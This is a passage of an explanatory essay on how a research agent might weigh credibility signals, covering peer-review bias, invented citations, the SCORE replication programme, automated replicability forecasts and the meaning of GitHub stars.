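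The evidence that reviewers penalize the novice is weaker than the evidence that they favor the laureate. When the invitation named Inoua, the people who agreed to review were milder, and the difference from anonymous review was no longer significant. The study also used only one manuscript in one finance journal, so it can't establish the general size of the effect. *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review of abstracts*, which covers a broader range of disciplines, found only weak evidence of such bias.

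These experiments show that names influence reviewers, but because they hold the paper constant, they can't test whether prestigious authors do sounder work. Even if famous authors' papers are better on average, someone who has read a paper should need the author's name much less than someone who has seen only the title.

Acceptance rates can't settle the question either. Researchers who analysed more than 110,000 submissions to *Science* and *Science Advances* found that the journals accepted 11.6% of papers from the most prestigious institutions and 3.4% of those from the least prestigious. In the University of Vermont's account of the study, lead author Sam Zhang says the gap probably reflects both the quality of the work and the authors' status. Papers from elite institutions got past the editors more often but were then rejected more often in peer review, which is what you'd expect if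 editors had set a lower bar for them.

A better test would check whether findings held up, but little work has done this so far beyond the predictions of Wu and colleagues, which were higher for authors with long publication records but not for those at prestigious universities. *Does double-blind peer review reduce bias?* (2021) has indirect evidence from ICLR, a conference that began hiding authors' names from reviewers in 2018. Scores for the most prestigious authors fell after the change. Papers the conference rejected before the change later got more citations than those it rejected afterwards, so hiding names may have helped reviewers pick out weak work. However, other things about the conference could have changed in the same years.

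An agent that gives a paper credit for both its journal and its famous author may be counting the author's name twice, because reviewers who saw the name have already taken it into account.

The author name on a paper may also be false. 机器之心's *恶劣骗局！AI垃圾论文乱加大佬作者，Hinton、李飞飞、LeCun、吴恩达等中招* (2026) relays a Times Higher Education investigation of obscure journals that published AI-written papers under the names of well-known researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun. Alan Said, a computer scientist in Gothenburg, learned from a Google Scholar alert that a paper had been falsely published under his name. After he complained, the journal replaced his name with another person's, and two days later with a third person's. Once a search index picks up such a paper, the paper can appear on the real researcher's profile, where an agent would have no obvious reason to doubt it.

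### What reviewers don't check

Peer reviewers may not check a paper's details closely. On the 2021 NeurIPS review form, a reviewer who chose "fairly confident", the middle of five confidence levels, was also stating that they had not carefully checked the mathematics and other details.

Reviewers also rarely check references, so citations invented by language models can get through. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, looked up titles cited in 17,842 papers from three leading conferences on language processing, then checked by hand the papers with titles they couldn't match in databases. They found 20 papers from 2024 that cited at least one work that doesn't exist, and 275 from 2025, including 3.7% of all papers at that year's EMNLP conference. Since they checked only some of the references, the true numbers are probably higher.

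Invented references also get through peer review at NeurIPS. *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers* (Shmatko, Adam and colleagues) lists 100 of them, including one to work by "John Doe and Jane Smith". GPTZero sells the tool that found them, but anyone can look up the examples. They came from 53 papers, about 1% of those accepted. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) says three to five reviewers had seen each paper. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) estimates that papers in four large archives contained at least 146,932 invented references in 2025, and that journals and preprint moderators caught only a fraction of such errors.

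Reviewers understandably miss invented references. A typical paper in Sakai and colleagues' set has about 39 references, most of the affected papers seem to have only one or two false ones, and someone outside the exact specialty wouldn't recognise them. An invented reference means that the authors didn't look at everything they cited, which is a reason to check the rest of the paper more carefully. It doesn't make the paper's main result wrong, and it doesn't prove that a model wrote the text, because authors can copy a bad entry from a reference manager or Google Scholar.

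An agent can do this check with little effort, but it shouldn't overreact to one failed lookup. When Sakai and colleagues' software failed to match just one reference in a paper, the paper contained an invented reference only about 5% of the time, because most mismatches came from errors in reading the PDF. When the software failed to match four or more, the figure was 77%.

Reviewers have also been able to assume that people who submit a good paper understand it. The organisers of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, no longer assume this. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says that AI has made it much easier to produce papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problem or the area. For the 2027 conference, each submission needs a 20- to 30-minute video in which an author appears on screen and explains the work. STOC's *Author Video Instructions*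 allow authors to prepare the slides with AI, but a human author has to give the talk. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, though they may reject a paper for a poor talk alone.

The video tests whether the authors understand their result, not whether it is correct, since a proof can be correct even if nobody on the author list can explain it. But authors who understand their proof are more likely to notice a gap and can answer questions about it. Agents get no direct benefit because STOC will not publish the videos. STOC has also decided to show reviewers the authors' names, partly so that authors stand behind their work, and accepts the risk of bias that Tomkins and colleagues measured.

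Rising submissions are part of the pressure on peer review. STOC's list for 2027 has 1,665 submissions, up from about 800 in each of the two previous years, and ICLR went from 20,000 to 60,000 in a year. In the NeurIPS experiments, review was no less consistent in 2021 than in 2014, despite a fivefold rise in submissions, but those experiments took place before this recent growth and before authors could generate whole papers with AI.

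### From buying journals to judging papers

Conferences and journals don't promise that everything they publish is correct, though readers often treat acceptance as such a promise. Lee (2026), in *Critically Engaged Pragmatism*, uses the term "inference by false ascent" to explain how such misreadings arise. Someone designs a measure for a specific purpose. Others then describe it in more abstract terms, and because the abstract description seems to cover many purposes, they start using the measure for those too. The impact factor began as a way to help librarians decide which journals to buy. People then came to treat it as a measure of "scientific impact", and went on to rate individual articles and their authors by it, which it was never designed for.

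A conference committee has to fill a programme, so it weighs originality and likely interest along with soundness. Readers therefore can't tell from the label "top-tier paper" which of these qualities the reviewers liked.

Lee argues that automated tools for evaluating research are especially prone to this because their scores are so easy to reuse for other purposes. PaperQA2 comes close to this when it uses journal quality to judge relevance, since a journal's standing doesn't affect whether a passage about blood tests answers the hospital's question.

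Some venues, such as NeurIPS, publish the reviews of accepted papers, so an agent can see what the reviewers examined and what worried them rather than rely on the venue's name. A review by someone who worked through the proof and found one repairable gap is real evidence about soundness. If three reviewers praise the idea but say they didn't check the details, their reviews and the paper's acceptance add little evidence about whether it is sound.

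## The SCORE programme: which signals went with results that held up

The peer-review experiments did not show whether the papers' findings held up. The largest set of social science findings that other researchers have checked comes from SCORE (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence), a programme that DARPA, the US defence research agency, began funding in 2019. According to Zimmer (2026) in the New York Times, Adam Russell, then a programme manager at the agency, wanted a kind of credit score for science. In an interview with Brown (2026), *A More Mature Approach to Credibility Is Needed*, Brian Nosek, one of SCORE's leaders, explains that replications are slow and expensive, so even a reasonably valid automatic indicator would help people decide which findings to check first.

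The programme's own summary, the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), describes a project of 865 researchers. They sampled claims from 3,900 papers published between 2009 and 2018 in 62 journals, in fields from criminology to marketing. Some teams reran the original analyses, some analysed the same data in other ways, and some repeated studies with new data. Others tried to forecast the replications. Each type of check took a lot of expert work, so each covered only 100 to 164 papers. The main results came out in April 2026.

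### Thirteen ways to count a success

*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, by Andrew Tyner and colleagues, reports the replications of 274 claims from 164 papers. The researchers used the original materials where they could and had each plan reviewed in advance. The median replication had a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original one, so small samples can't explain many of the failures unless the true effects were much smaller than originally reported.

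In 49.3% of papers, the replication found a statistically significant effect in the original direction. In 40.4% it found no significant effect, and in 9.7% it found a significant effect in the opposite direction. Counting every claim separately, instead of giving each paper equal weight, raises the success rate to 55.1%. The median effect, expressed as a correlation, fell from 0.25 to 0.10, so the share of variation it accounts for (the correlation squared) fell from about 6% to 1%.

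You'd expect some of that drop from choosing only positive results. A study that overestimates its effect by luck is more likely to reach significance, so a collection of significant results contains too many overestimates. SCORE's own selection rule probably contributed little, because about 90% of all the claims in a subset of 200 papers were significant. Most of the filtering had probably happened earlier, when authors and journals decided what to publish.

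The success rate of 49.3% depends on using statistical significance as the criterion. Tyner and colleagues also applied 12 other criteria, and the rates ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%. The same replication can succeed by one criterion and fail by another. Suppose an original study found a correlation of 0.25 in a sample of 206, and its replication found 0.10 in a sample of 545, which are SCORE's median values. The replication's 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.18. It excludes zero, so the replication succeeds by the usual criterion. It also excludes 0.25, so the replication fails the strictest criterion, which requires the original effect to lie inside the new interval.

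The most lenient criterion pools the two studies, which here gives a correlation of about 0.14, clearly above zero. If the replication had found only 0.05, which is not significantly different from zero, the pooled correlation would be about 0.11 and the replication would still count as a success. Pooling reuses the original result, so it doesn't test that result independently.

Anyone who grades an agent against SCORE's outcomes therefore has to choose which replication criterion to use. An agent that gives every paper a 75% chance of replicating is almost perfectly calibrated under the pooled criterion, with a Brier score of 0.19. Under the strictest criterion, the same answers score 0.42, far worse than the 0.25 it would get by always answering 50%. The criteria also often give different results for the same paper. The median correlation between two of them is 0.51, so if outcomes were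 evenly split, an agent that predicted one criterion perfectly would typically get about a quarter of its answers wrong under another.

Lakens (2026), in *There are 13 ways to analyse a replication study*, objects to treating the 13 criteria as rival measures of one thing, and particularly to taking their median. If the original authors made a claim because their result passed a significance test, a replication should establish whether new data pass the same test. If they also treated the size of the effect as part of the claim, the replication should compare sizes too. Lakens regards the other 11 criteria as legitimate statistics that answer different questions. This argument assumes a philosophy of statistics that many Bayesians would not share, in which researchers fix their error rates in advance and then accept or reject claims. But it suggests that putting the criterion in the question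 is a sensible way to test an agent. For example, an agent could be asked, "Will a replication with 545 participants find a significant effect in the same direction?" That question has a definite answer, unlike "Is this paper credible?"

Even then, the test measures how well the agent forecasts study results, which is not quite the same as judging what is true. A wrong conclusion can still replicate if the original study and the replication use the same faulty measure.

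### What shared data and code are worth

Miske, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences*, looked for the data behind 600 papers by searching each paper, then the web, and then emailing the author. They got the authors' data for 146 papers, or 24.3%, and both data and code for 20.3%. For another 37 papers they found the original source, such as a public survey, from which an analyst could try to rebuild the dataset.

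Analysts then tried to reproduce the results of 145 papers. A reproduction was exact if every number matched, and approximate if every number came within 15% of its published value (or within 0.05, for p-values).

| What the analysts had | Papers | Exact | At least approximate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The authors' data and code | 83 | 75.0% | 88.1% |
| The authors' data only | 22 | 43.2% | 72.9% |
| A dataset they had to rebuild | 40 | 11.0% | 38.1% |

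These figures come from the accepted manuscript. WesternU's *Can Published Findings Be Reproduced?* reports that the published article covers 143 papers and has slightly higher rates, including 77% exact reproduction when data and code were both available. The rates are a little generous because, when several teams tried the same claim, Miske and colleagues kept the attempt closest to the original.

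In the table, analysts had data and code for about 82% of the papers that reproduced exactly and 30% of those that didn't. That likelihood ratio of 2.7 is large for this subject, but much of it reflects how hard the analysts' job was rather than whether the authors had made mistakes. Suppose researchers excluded people who gave inconsistent answers but didn't explain how they identified them. An analyst without the code would have to guess the rule, and might get a different number even though the published one is correct. The 11% for rebuilt datasets therefore doesn't mean that the other 89% of those papers contain errors.

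Selection is also a problem, because authors who share their data may be more careful than those who don't, or more confident that their results will reproduce. An author who finds a mistake while preparing the files may decide not to post them. Others have innocent reasons for withholding data, such as patients' privacy or a company's ownership of the records. We can't tell from the SCORE results which explanation is more common. Of the 600 papers, 455 were never tested for reproducibility. The share of the 600 that would reproduce at least approximately could therefore be anywhere from about 17%, if all the untested papers failed, to 93%, if they all passed.

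Journal policies help a little in judging whether sharing data is only a mark of unusually careful authors, because a journal that requires sharing gets data from reluctant authors as well as keen ones. Data were available for 87.5% of papers in journals that required authors to share data, 66.2% in journals that required both data and code, and 16.0% in journals with no such policy. Analysts exactly reproduced about 70% of the papers they tested from journals that required sharing, compared with 40.3% from journals with no policy. If sharing were only a mark of careful authors, papers from journals that require it should do no better than the rest.

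That comparison is suggestive at best, because the difference may be due to the fields. In 2018, 78% of the economics and political science journals had a policy on sharing or checking, compared with 7% of the journals in other fields. The statistical evidence was also weak, as Miske and colleagues acknowledge. Among papers from the few journals that checked reproducibility themselves before publication, 65.0% reproduced exactly, which was no better than for journals that only required sharing.

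An agent can use a journal's data-sharing policy to interpret missing data. If 16% of a journal's papers have data available, the agent can infer very little about the authors when a paper has none. If 87.5% do, missing data is unusual, and the agent should look for a stated reason. Missing data will be unusual more often in newer papers, because the share of SCORE's journals that require data sharing rose from 27% in 2018 to 52% in 2025.

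### Other analysts, same data

A paper's result can reproduce exactly and still depend on a choice that another competent analyst would have made differently. Aczel, Szaszi, Clelland and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, gave the data from each of 100 studies, along with the claim to test, to at least five analysts, who chose their own methods. Of the 504 reanalyses, 74% reached the original conclusion, 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found the opposite. The analysts unanimously supported the original claim for only 34 of the 100 studies, though a majority supported it for 80.

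Effect sizes varied more than the conclusions. With a fairly wide tolerance of 0.2 standard deviations, 57% of the individual reanalyses matched the original effect. Zimmer describes the 57% as the share of cases in which all five teams got roughly the same result as the original study, but that happened in only 23% of the studies.

These studies were probably more robust than average, because Aczel and colleagues left out any that failed a first attempt at reproduction. The type of study was a useful signal, and an agent can usually identify it from the abstract. In nearly half of the experiments, all the analysts upheld the original conclusion. They did so in fewer than a third of the observational studies, where researchers have more choices about what to compare and adjust for. Agents can also find sample size in the abstract, but it had no visible relationship with robustness.

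### Most indicators were barely better than nothing

Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Assessments of Credibility in the Social and Behavioral Sciences*, combined the results of all these checks to see whether papers that passed one also passed the others, and mostly they didn't. The correlations between the three kinds of repeatability were 0.30, −0.04 and −0.23. The figure for reproducibility and robustness is probably off, because papers that had failed to reproduce were less likely to get a robustness test. The correlations are also imprecise, because each relies on papers that went through both checks. Still, there is no sign here of a general "credibility" that one check could measure in place of the others.

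Across fields, too, higher reproducibility did not reliably go with higher replication rates. Education had the highest replication rate of the six fields (63%) but the lowest reproducibility (25%), while economics had the lowest replication rate (43%) and nearly the highest reproducibility (70%). The education figures come from only 13 replicated papers and about 9 reproduced ones, and the differences in replication between fields were no larger than chance would produce. The replications give an agent no reason to trust economics papers more because their code runs.

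The most important result for research agents is that the other indicators of credibility typically correlated only weakly with the repeatability measures. The Center for Open Science gives disciplinary norms and journal policies as examples of these indicators. The correlations had a median size of 0.08 and ranged from 0.01 to 0.55.

If 50 of 100 papers hold up and 50 of the 100 carry some signal, a correlation of 0.08 means that 27 of the 50 papers with the signal hold up, as do 23 of the 50 without it. If the signal were worthless, 25 in each group would hold up. A reader should therefore put the chance that a paper holds up at 54% if it has the signal and 46% if it doesn't. The same arithmetic works for the other correlations, again assuming even splits.

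| Correlation | What had this correlation | Chance with the signal | Chance without it | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | The median indicator | 54% | 46% | 1.2 |
| 0.30 | The most closely related pair of checks | 65% | 35% | 1.9 |
| 0.55 | The strongest indicator | 77.5% | 22.5% | 3.4 |

An agent that used the median indicator perfectly would have a Brier score of 0.248, compared with 0.25 if it ignored the indicator. It would need seven independent signals of that strength to raise its estimate of the probability that a result holds up from 50% to 75%.

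Even the median correlation of 0.08 may be an overestimate. It ignores whether each correlation was positive or negative, so chance alone would push it above zero. In samples of 100 to 164 papers, two unrelated variables typically have a correlation of 0.05 to 0.07 in one direction or the other. Many of the indicators may therefore have had no real relationship with whether findings held up.

The strongest correlation, 0.55, is harder to dismiss, although the best of many results is usually partly due to luck. Sharing both data and code has a similar correlation with exact reproduction, about 0.52 going by the figures in Miske and colleagues. This makes sense, since the analysts needed the code for the check. But a signal that predicts exact reproduction well may be no use for predicting replication.

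SCORE also had little chance of finding a strong effect of venue, because all 62 of its journals were reasonably good. The researchers picked journals that were well regarded and published enough quantitative work. A journal's prestige might be a fairly good predictor of soundness across everything an agent finds online, from leading journals to ones that accept any submission, and still have almost no correlation with soundness among these 62. The results give an agent good reason not to prefer one respected social science journal to another, but they don't show that predatory journals are as reliable as respected ones.

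The sample is also limited to quantitative papers that reported a positive result, and which of them were replicated depended partly on cost. All the papers appeared by 2018, before language models could write a convincing paper. None of the fields is much like machine learning or clinical medicine, the two that matter most to the hospital's agent.

### What people could predict

People predicted replication better than the typical indicator did. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers* (Mody and colleagues, 2026) compares the two ways SCORE collected human forecasts. In Replication Markets, participants answered surveys and traded assets whose value depended on whether a replication succeeded, so the market price served as a forecast. In the repliCATS project, small groups judged a claim, discussed it and judged it again, and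 the researchers then combined the judgements mathematically.

The Center for Open Science reports success rates of 76% and 78%, but these are each project's best results from several ways of scoring or combining its forecasts. The median was 73% for Replication Markets (range 68% to 76%) and 68% for repliCATS (range 59% to 78%). The Center's summary appears to attach the two best figures to the wrong projects. The repliCATS range is wide partly because the researchers had so many options. The dataset described in *repliCATS-SCORE* has group forecasts from 38 methods of combining the same judgements, and the method that looks best afterwards probably does so partly by luck.

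Mody and colleagues scored the forecasts against only 37 replications, so the difference between 68% and 78% is four papers, and a success rate of 73% is compatible with a true rate from about 57% to 85%. Zimmer gives a similar success rate, about three-quarters, but puts the number of replications at 132, which would make the estimate considerably more precise.

When a claim that replicated is paired with one that didn't, the one that replicated had the higher forecast 76% of the time in both projects, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Unlike accuracy, this measure doesn't depend on the cutoff between a yes and a no. It shows that the forecasters could tell the two groups apart, though with plenty of mistakes.

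A forecasting study outside SCORE had a similar result. Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026), in *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*, found a correlation of 0.43 between market prices and outcomes, and 0.26 between survey forecasts and outcomes. With only 28 replications, the survey result could easily be due to chance. They concluded that people learn much more from running a replication than from forecasting one.

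Getting 73% correct on evenly split outcomes is equivalent to a correlation of 0.46. That is close to the top of the range in Abatayo and colleagues, where correlations between forecasts and replication outcomes ran from −0.10 to 0.47, with a median of 0.23. The median is lower partly because it includes forecasts by software, and none of SCORE's three automated systems was consistently good at identifying claims that would replicate.

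## Machine forecasts of which findings replicate

Forecasts take days of experts' time, so SCORE also tried to get them from software. This looked promising at first, because while the programme was getting under way, two research groups reported that software could predict replications about as well as experts.

### Early successes on small samples

For *Predicting the replicability of social science lab experiments* (2019), Altmejd, Dreber and colleagues collected 131 findings from psychology and economics that other researchers had tried to replicate, 56 of them successfully. They recorded dozens of features of each study, from its p-value to its number of authors, and trained a random forest to predict which findings had replicated. A random forest averages the answers of many decision trees, each a chain of questions such as "Were there more than 80 participants?" It was right about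 70% of the time on studies left out of its training. The team then registered forecasts for 21 replications of experiments from *Nature* and *Science* before the results were in, and 71% were correct.

In the second result, the program was right about 15 findings, only two more than if it had always answered "yes", because 13 of the 21 findings replicated. Its probabilities were off by 43 percentage points on average, compared with 30 for a prediction market on the same studies and 50 for someone who always answers 50%.

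The program relied most on the original study's p-value, effect size and statistical power, which carry much the same information. It also helped to know whether the finding was an interaction, meaning that the effect of one thing depends on another (for example, a reminder makes people save more only if they are anxious). Only 8 of 41 interactions replicated, compared with 48 of the 90 other findings. Interactions therefore made up 14% of the successes and 44% of the failures. This gives a likelihood ratio of about 0.3, which lowers a 43% chance of replicating to 20%. An agent can often spot an interaction from the abstract. But Altmejd and colleagues warn that interactions often need larger samples, so some of these replications may have been too small to detect a real effect.

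Altmejd and colleagues also foresaw that authors would try to raise their scores from such a program. Longer papers replicated less often, but if authors cut their papers for this reason, length would no longer help predict replication, another example of Campbell's law.

Yang, Youyou and Uzzi (2020) trained a model on the text of papers, and it predicted replication better than one trained on the papers' reported statistics. *Toward A Robust Method for Understanding the Replicability of Research* (Gelman, Clark and colleagues, 2021) reports its accuracy as 69%. The 2023 predictions for more than 14,000 psychology papers also came from a model trained on text. Mottelson and Kontogiorgos (2023) tried to repeat that work in *Replicating replicability modeling of psychology papers* and found duplicate papers in the training data. They also found that the model's predictions were correlated with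 language style, which doesn't cause a finding to replicate. A model that relies partly on style could easily go wrong on a new field, or on papers that a language model has polished.

### SCORE's three systems

SCORE paid for three automated systems. One of them, Synthetic Markets from Pennsylvania State University, is a prediction market in which all the traders are small programs, or bots. *A Synthetic Prediction Market for Estimating Confidence in Published Work* (Rajtmajer, Griffin and colleagues, 2022) describes a prototype. Software reduces each paper to 41 numbers. Only seven are statistical, such as the p-value and sample size, while 24 describe the paper's citations, authors or venue. Each bot then buys shares in either "will replicate" or "will not replicate", but only if the paper's numbers are close enough to the region where that bot trades. Every purchase raises the price of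 that outcome, and the closing price of "will replicate" is the forecast. Training keeps the bots that make money on papers with known outcomes, adds slightly altered copies of them, and deletes the rest.

The prototype scored only 68 of 192 papers from earlier replication projects, and it was right on 89% of those. No bot traded on the other 65% of papers because none had been trained on a similar enough paper. Guessing at random on those would have lowered its overall accuracy to about 64%. Declining to answer is still sensible, and a research agent could do the same.

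MACROSCORE, a project from the University of Southern California, used a knowledge graph, a database of things and the links between them. Sun, Qiu and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing scientific research papers with knowledge graphs*, describe combining details from each paper, such as sample and effect sizes, with a wider view of the research around it. The project's page, *Scoring Scientific Research*, lists co-author networks, citation networks and social media as sources for that wider view.

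The third system, A+, came from the company Two Six Technologies. Its forerunner appears to be a system described in a paper by Gelman and colleagues. That system reads a PDF, labels each passage by type, such as methods or results, and extracts details such as how many participants the researchers excluded. It then links each statistical test to the study it belongs to, so that a small sample in one experiment doesn't count against another in the same paper. The system correctly classified 10 of 11 test cases, which is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from 59% to nearly 100%. With so few cases, and with forecasts based only on the p-value and whether the paper reported an effect size, the test doesn't show whether the elaborate structure helps.

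These results did not hold for SCORE's own replications. *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* (Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) reports that the three systems matched the spread of human judgements modestly well but failed to separate claims that replicated from claims that didn't.

These two results are compatible. The programme had human judgements on many claims but replication outcomes for only a few, so the teams designed the systems to predict what experts would say. Suppose a system's scores have a correlation of 0.4 with the experts' forecasts, and those forecasts have a correlation of 0.46 with the outcomes, which is equivalent to being right 73% of the time. If the scores contain no information about the outcomes beyond what they share with the experts' forecasts, their correlation with the outcomes is 0.4 × 0.46, or about 0.18. That is equivalent to being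 right about 59% of the time, which would be hard to distinguish from guessing if there were only a few dozen replications. Matching the spread of judgements is easier still. Randomly shuffling the experts' forecasts among the claims would make them worthless without changing their spread.

A system that imitates experts may also learn their bad habits. Rajtmajer and colleagues noted in 2022 that researchers judge credibility partly by a journal's reputation, and SCORE found that most indicators of credibility had little to do with whether findings held up.

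### People and bots in the same market

Imitating experts can't be the whole explanation, because bots trained on real outcomes did no better. In *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues (2026) trained bots on 402 replication outcomes and had them trade on 30 SCORE claims in six fields. They also ran hybrid markets, in which the bots traded alongside researchers from the relevant field for 12 hours, and human-only markets for 15 of the claims. The markets ran in April 2023, before the outcomes were published.

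On their own, the bots predicted that all 30 claims would replicate, with prices between 0.61 and 0.76, but 17 did. Their closing prices had a Brier score of 0.249, about the same as always answering 50%. The training data may be part of the problem, since 351 of the 402 outcomes came from psychology and economics and only eight from sociology. But the bots did worst in psychology, the field with the most training data.

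Adding people made the prices more varied, but hardly more accurate. The hybrid markets got 16 of the 30 claims right and had a Brier score of 0.246. On the 15 claims that all three kinds of market covered, the people-only markets got nine right, the bots eight and the hybrids seven. Chakravorti and colleagues conclude that hybrid markets mostly match or beat bots alone, and the hybrids' average error was lower in four of the six fields. In psychology, though, the average error was 0.52 for the hybrid market and 0.38 for people alone, so the bots may have obscured useful information. Each field had only five claims, so none of these differences means much.

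### A public competition

The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge* (2025) was open to anyone with an automated forecasting method. For each claim, teams received a sentence or two stating the result, details of the article, and the effect size and p-value where available. They had to estimate the probability that the claim would replicate. The outcomes in the first round were unpublished, which matters because a language model tested on older replications may have been trained on their results.

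In Round 1, ten teams submitted 30 sets of forecasts for 132 SCORE claims. Every team's best set did better than random forecasts, which would score about 0.33, but worse than forecasting 50% for every claim. The organisers then released the outcomes for those claims as training data.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the claims | SCORE | SCORE | Replicability Project: Health Behavior |
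| Claims with outcomes | 132 | 130 | 41 |
| Teams | 10 | 15 | 15 |
| Teams that beat 0.25 | 0 | 15 | 8 |
| Claims that replicated | 52% | 55% | 46% |
| Gap between the top and bottom fifths of forecasts | 4 points | 45 points | 32 points |

A preprint about the first two rounds, also titled *Predicting Replicability Challenge*, reports that median accuracy rose from 51% in round 1 to 63% in round 2. Given one claim that replicated and one that didn't, the median model gave the first a higher score 66% of the time, up from 53%. SCORE's human forecasters reached 76%, though on a different set of claims.

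The likelihood ratio for a model's score is the odds that a claim replicates given that score, divided by the odds before seeing it. In Round 2, 55% of all claims replicated, which is odds of 1.22 to 1. Among the fifth of claims that the models rated highest, 78% replicated, or 3.55 to 1, so a score in the top fifth had a ratio of about 2.9. In the bottom fifth, 33% replicated, for a ratio of about 0.4. In Round 3, 46% of all claims replicated, and the Center for Open Science reports rates of 61% for the top fifth and 29% for the bottom fifth, which give ratios of about 1.8 and 0.5. In Round 1, the ratios were close to 1.

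A ratio of 2.9 is high compared with those for most of the signals in SCORE, but it probably overstates how well the models performed. Teams could submit up to three sets of forecasts per round, and the figures pool each team's best set, which the organisers identified after they knew the outcomes.

This selection matters most in Round 3, because luck affects scores more on 41 claims than on 130. A worthless set of forecasts that randomly assigns each claim either 35% or 65% has an expected Brier score of 0.2725, but on 41 evenly split claims it would beat 0.25 about one time in six. A team with three independent sets like this would have a better than 40% chance of beating 0.25 with at least one. If all 15 teams had used such worthless methods, about six would have beaten the benchmark in Round 3, close to the eight that did. On the 130 claims of Round 2, each such team would have had only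 about a 14% chance, so luck can't explain why all 15 succeeded.

### Why the scores got worse in Round 3

The Brier score has three parts, which help to explain the decline:

Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + calibration error

Uncertainty is the base rate, the share of claims that hold up, multiplied by one minus the base rate. It is highest, at 0.25, when half the claims hold up, and no forecaster can change it. Resolution and calibration error both depend on grouping the claims by the forecast they received. Resolution is the squared gap between each group's success rate and the base rate, averaged over all claims. Calibration error is the squared gap between each group's forecast and its success rate, averaged the same way.

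In the invented example from the first section, 60 claims carried a signal and 67% of them held up, while 25% of the other 40 did. Uncertainty is 0.25 and resolution is 0.042. An agent that forecasts 67% and 25% has no calibration error, so it scores 0.208. An agent that forecasts 100% and 0% sorts the claims the same way, so it has the same resolution. Its calibration error of 0.092 raises its score to 0.30.

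In the competition, uncertainty hardly changed between rounds (0.249, 0.247 and 0.249), so Round 3 was not an inherently harder task. But resolution fell from about 0.020 in Round 2 to about 0.010 in Round 3, if we treat the top fifth, the bottom fifth and everything in between as three groups. Resolution depends on squared gaps, so it roughly halved when the gap between the top and bottom fifths narrowed from 45 points to 32.

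Calibration also got worse, and the changed base rate is a likely reason. The teams had seen just over half of the claims replicate in each of the two earlier rounds. A team that carried over Round 2's 55% would have been about nine points too high on average in Round 3, and an error of that size on every claim adds 0.09², or about 0.008, to the score. These rough figures give 0.249 − 0.010 + 0.008, or 0.247, so a little overconfidence would have been enough to push a team's score above 0.25.

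The Center for Open Science says the base rate is only part of the explanation. The claims also came from a different project, and there were few of them. If four more had replicated, the rate would have been 56% and the teams' expectations would have been about right. The most confident forecasts were also right much less often than their confidence implied, which may be ordinary overconfidence.

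An agent that uses such a forecast should therefore use its likelihood ratio and ignore its probability. Suppose the hospital's agent believes that 30% of new methods like the one in the preprint work as well as claimed, and such a model puts the preprint in its top fifth. The Round 3 ratio would raise the 30% to 44%, and the Round 2 ratio would raise it to 55%. The model itself might give 80%, because it learned from claims that replicated more often. Even the ratio may not apply to this preprint, since no team trained its model to judge machine-learning methods for medical records.

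### How far there is to go

It's unclear what made the Round 2 models better. Teams could use language models, agents built on them or older machine-learning methods, and the organisers didn't identify the winners' methods when they announced the results. The new training data is an obvious possible explanation, since the Round 1 outcomes came from the same programme as the Round 2 claims. That would also fit the weaker results on health behaviour. The Center for Open Science requires every team to publish a description of its methods after the challenge ends, and it promised a fuller analysis for autumn 2026, including a comparison with SCORE's own automated systems.

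*Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models* (2025) took a different approach, rerunning social science studies with model-generated answers in place of people's. Findings that had failed to replicate with people mostly failed with the models too, and some that had replicated with people also replicated with the models. GPT-4o did no better than much smaller open models. A failure to replicate with simulated participants is weak evidence against a finding, though, because the models also missed some real effects.

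After Round 2, the Center for Open Science wrote that automated forecasts would need to score consistently below 0.20 to be a viable way of evaluating research. If half the claims replicated, a perfectly calibrated model would score 0.20 if it could sort them into two equal groups, one in which 72% replicated and another in which 28% did. Brian Nosek told Zimmer in April 2026 that the software was picking up "some kind of signal" but would need to be much more accurate before it could be used on its own.

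The Center for Open Science is also building a harder test for language-model agents. According to its *From Open Science to AI*, agents will assess a full sample of papers for reproducibility, robustness and replicability, and expert teams will assess some of the same papers for comparison. For replicability, the agents will have to predict results that nobody has yet observed.

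## Fake stars on GitHub

The hospital's agent also has to choose between two repositories, one with 9,000 stars and one with 35. According to *What's in a GitHub Star?* (2018), developers mostly star a project because they like it, want to find it again or are using it, and only the last reason involves running the code. Yet three out of four developers said they consider the number of stars before using or contributing to a project.

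### What honest stars measure

Koch, Klein and Johns (2024), in *The Fault in Our Stars*, compared stars with downloads for nearly 926,000 PHP, Ruby and JavaScript packages. They used distance correlation, which runs from 0 to 1 and also picks up relationships that don't follow a straight line. The correlation was 0.47 for PHP, 0.33 for Ruby and 0.14 for JavaScript. About a quarter of the PHP packages and a fifth of the Ruby ones had many downloads but few stars. Koch and colleagues think these are mostly small utilities that other packages install automatically, so the developers who rely on them may never see their GitHub pages.

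Downloads aren't the same as use either, so the team also looked for 58 JavaScript libraries on the home pages of the 100,000 most popular websites. The number of sites using a library had a correlation of 0.61 with its stars and 0.63 with its downloads. That is much better than 0.14, but a library had to be recognisable from a browser to be included, which favoured large and well-known ones. Even in this group there were striking exceptions. Svelte had 74,523 stars and turned up on four sites, while jQuery had 58,170 stars and turned up on 48,755. (Svelte may simply be harder to detect in a finished website.)

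Stars seem to be a better guide among packages that are already popular. *On the Popularity of GitHub Applications* (2015) found a rank correlation of 0.68 between stars and dependents (other packages that need the package to run) in a sample drawn from the packages with the most dependents. *On the Diversity of Software Package Popularity Metrics* (2019) covered npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages, and found a rank correlation of only 0.42 even between downloads and dependents.

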